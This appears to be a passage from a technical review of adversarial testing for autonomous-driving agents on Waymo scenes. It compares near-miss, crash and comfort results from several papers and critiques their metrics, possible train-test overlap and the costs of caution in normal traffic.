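These win rates come from games and do not carry over to driving. In Go, one side has to lose and the attacker makes half of the moves, whereas a car can often escape trouble by slowing down and the attacker may control only one vehicle among many. The results do support two parts of the protocol, which are looking for updated versions of old attacks (the source of the 47%) and looking for new kinds of attack (the source of the 91%).

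### Rare events in recorded traffic

A newly trained attacker may behave in ways that no driver would. Recorded emergencies avoid this problem because the dangerous behaviour happened in real traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests its agents on four kinds of rare event from another 500 Waymo segments. The table gives the share of segments that contain each kind and the near-miss rates when the surrounding traffic reacts to the agent.

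| Kind of event | Share of segments | Number of scenes, out of 500 | Near misses, ADV-0 | Near misses, *CAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short time to collision | 7.4% | 37 | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Two road users in the same spot less than a second apart | 3.4% | 17 | 74.6% | 91.7% |
| Hard braking or high jerk | 3.2% | 16 | 55.4% | 85.4% |
| Unusual movements | 5.2% | 26 | 58.6% | 73.1% |

The paper doesn't say what its percentages are percentages of. The results for *CAT* suggest that 500 is the right base. For example, 85.4% is 41 near misses in 48 drives, which fits 16 scenes and three training runs. The rates in the groups of 37 and 26 scenes also fit three runs. In the second group, 91.7% fits 16 scenes better than 17. The rates for ADV-0 do not match whole numbers of near misses over three or five runs, so they may be averages over a different set of runs.

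The four groups contain at most 96 scenes, and fewer if the groups overlap. In the smallest group, one scene changes a run's result by about six percentage points.

None of the 500 test segments appeared in the training set, but researchers cut several overlapping nine-second windows from each of Waymo's 20-second recordings. The paper does not report whether windows from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets. If they could, an agent could have trained at the same junction, among the same cars, a few seconds before or after the test scene.

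#### What the measures leave out

The next table averages results over the four kinds of event. "Reacting" traffic follows simple driving rules, and "replayed" traffic repeats the recording. The danger rate is the share of time when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 6 metres per second squared.

| Agent's training | Traffic | Near-miss rate | Shortest time to collision | Danger rate | Mean jerk (m/s³) |
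|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | Reacting | 63.5% | 0.99 s | 33.7% | 1.65 |
| ADV-0 | Replayed | 61.0% | 1.53 s | 36.5% | 1.62 |
| *CAT* | Reacting | 83.0% | 0.83 s | 44.8% | 1.88 |
| *CAT* | Replayed | 75.4% | 1.42 s | 51.2% | 1.98 |
| Hand-written adversary | Reacting | 74.5% | 0.86 s | 48.8% | 2.13 |
| Hand-written adversary | Replayed | 68.8% | 1.60 s | 52.1% | 2.20 |
| Log replay | Reacting | 89.5% | 0.59 s | 69.7% | 2.78 |
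| Log replay | Replayed | 85.1% | 0.98 s | 68.5% | 2.72 |

ADV-0's agents had the lowest near-miss rate for every kind of event, in both kinds of traffic. With reacting traffic, their rate was about 20 points lower than that of *CAT*'s agents, while repeated runs typically differed by four to six points. This is encouraging evidence that training against generated attacks also helps in situations that no adversary created.

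An encounter counts as a near miss here only if the agent came within half a metre of another road user, or within one second of a collision, and did not crash. The paper gives no crash rates for these scenes, so a lower near-miss rate could in principle mean more crashes.

In the table, all four kinds of agent had more near misses when the other cars reacted to them than when the cars were replayed, although reacting cars ought to make driving safer. Replayed cars do not brake for the agent, so some near misses may have turned into crashes and not been counted as near misses.

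The danger rate is also hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. One is the need for hard braking described above, and the other is how often the agent violates the safe distances of a formal safety model. Under the first definition, even ADV-0's agents would need an emergency stop to avoid a collision a third of the time. That seems high even for scenes chosen for their danger, so it is safer to use the measure to compare agents than to describe their driving.

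The ranking by time to collision is less clear. In replayed traffic, agents trained against the hand-written adversary had a slightly longer time to collision than ADV-0's agents (1.60 seconds compared with 1.53), but their results varied by about half a second.

The paper also does not report speed or route completion for these scenes. A slow agent might reach the junction after the danger has passed and appear to have handled it well.

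### Unavoidable crashes and realism limits

Both tests need some limit on how dangerous a scene can be. A scene in which no possible driver could avoid a crash can't be used to tell which agent drives better, and including many such scenes makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a crash is unavoidable in 30 of 100 test scenes, and two agents crash in 35 and 40 scenes. Over all 100 scenes, the first agent has 12.5% fewer crashes than the second. Over the 70 scenes where a crash is avoidable, it has half as many, with 5 crashes against 10.

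One could filter the test scenes with an expert driver that knows the future, as AlignADV does for training scenes. But an imperfect expert may throw out scenes that a better driver would survive, so it is best to report results with and without the filter. Impact speed is also worth reporting, since braking before an unavoidable crash is still useful.

Limiting the attackers' behaviour creates the opposite risk, since it can remove hazards that real drivers face. Chen and colleagues found that crash rates fell as they increased $\beta$, the weight on obeying traffic law. At $\beta=0.1$, the car behind in the left lane learned to accelerate suddenly and ram the car under test. Most people would not blame the victim for that crash, so a higher $\beta$ seems reasonable.

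An attacker that always obeyed traffic law would leave out much of the behaviour that causes severe crashes. Chen and colleagues cite crash data from 2010 to 2017 in which sudden lane changes caused about 17% of severe crashes, speeding 12.8% and tailgating 11.2%. An agent tested only against law-abiding attackers could pass without meeting a driver who tailgates or runs a red light.

A traffic model can have a similar effect without an explicit rule, because it will rarely generate drivers who run red lights if its training data contain few of them.

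A sensible compromise is to enforce physical limits strictly, because an agent learns nothing useful from a car that can turn on the spot, but to vary the limits on behaviour. Chen and colleagues did something like this by repeating their test with different values of $\beta$. Varying the behavioural limits shows whether an agent does well only against attackers that obey the law.

### The cost to ordinary driving

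An agent can become safer under attack by driving more slowly, keeping longer gaps or not entering a junction. Every test against attackers therefore needs a matching test in normal traffic, where such caution can considerably reduce progress. Under log replay, Zhang and colleagues' agent trained against hand-written attacks covered about ten percentage points less of its route than one that had never faced an attack.

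Learning to handle attacks with ADV-0 seems to have made agents better at normal driving too. Averaged over six learning algorithms, ADV-0 agents covered 74.2% of their route under log replay and crashed in 15.9% of scenes, compared with 69.2% and 20.9% for agents trained on log replay. The ADV-0 agents still crashed far too often for any real use.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that the two motion planners' planned paths incurred a larger penalty for deviating from 10 metres per second after fine-tuning. The penalty rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for PlanTF and from 0.60 to 0.65 for SMART. The researchers interpret this as more cautious driving.

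The evidence for that reading is weak. The score for progress along the route rose by 16% for PlanTF and 14% for SMART, which would be unexpected if the plans were slower. The speed penalty also does not distinguish plans that were too slow from those that were too fast, and both increases are smaller than the variation in the results. Comfort improved, as penalties for harsh acceleration and jerk fell by more than a quarter for both planners.

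#### A separate test in normal traffic

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports speed and acceleration separately for normal and adversarial traffic. Its method is also called SAGE but is unrelated to the attack generator of that name. During training, an expert takes over whenever the agent seems about to get into trouble, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. In the Waymo experiments, the expert is another driving policy that Hu and colleagues trained beforehand.

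The decision to take over depends on a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Hu and colleagues combine its predictions into a "fear" score $F$ and compare it with a threshold $H$:

$$F=\beta\,\hat c+(1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma,\qquad H=H_{\max}-\rho\,(H_{\max}-H_{\min})$$

Here

- $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation and $\hat\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty;
- $\beta$ sets the balance between the two, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the lane-change test;
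- $\rho$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the model's recent predictions get worse;
- $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest allowed thresholds.

The expert takes over when $F$ exceeds the threshold $H$. Suppose $F$ is 0.5 and $H$ can vary between 0.3 and 0.7. In a familiar situation with $\rho=0.2$, $H$ is 0.62 and the agent keeps control. In an unfamiliar one with $\rho=0.8$, $H$ drops to 0.38 and the expert takes over.

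Hu and colleagues trained on 400 Waymo scenes and tested on 100 others, with five training runs per method. FNI-RL is an earlier method that also learns to predict danger.

| Method | Crash rate, adversarial | Crash rate, normal | Success rate, normal | Speed, normal (m/s) | Acceleration, normal (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43.8% | 21.2% | 71.0% | 9.26 | 1.41 |
| TD3 | 46.6% | 20.6% | 73.4% | 9.43 | 1.50 |
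| FNI-RL | 29.0% | 12.4% | 83.8% | 8.87 | 1.15 |
| Hu and colleagues | 13.2% | 8.8% | 88.4% | 8.79 | 1.01 |

In normal traffic, their agent drove about 5% more slowly than the SAC agent, accelerated more gently and crashed less than half as often. It also completed more of its drives, so it did not avoid crashes merely by staying still. If the results hold up elsewhere, the lower speed is a small drawback compared with the reduction in crashes.

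The adversarial result is weaker evidence about unseen attackers because the attacks in training and testing came from the same procedure, which shifts the predicted behaviour of nearby cars towards more dangerous outcomes. Hu and colleagues did not train new attackers against the finished agent. Their method also had an expert's help during training, unlike SAC and TD3, so the lower crash rates cannot be credited to adversarial training alone.

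For the same reason, the table does not show how much adversarial training alone worsens driving in normal traffic. Measuring that would require training the same method with and without attacks, then comparing speed, comfort and route completion on unmodified recordings.
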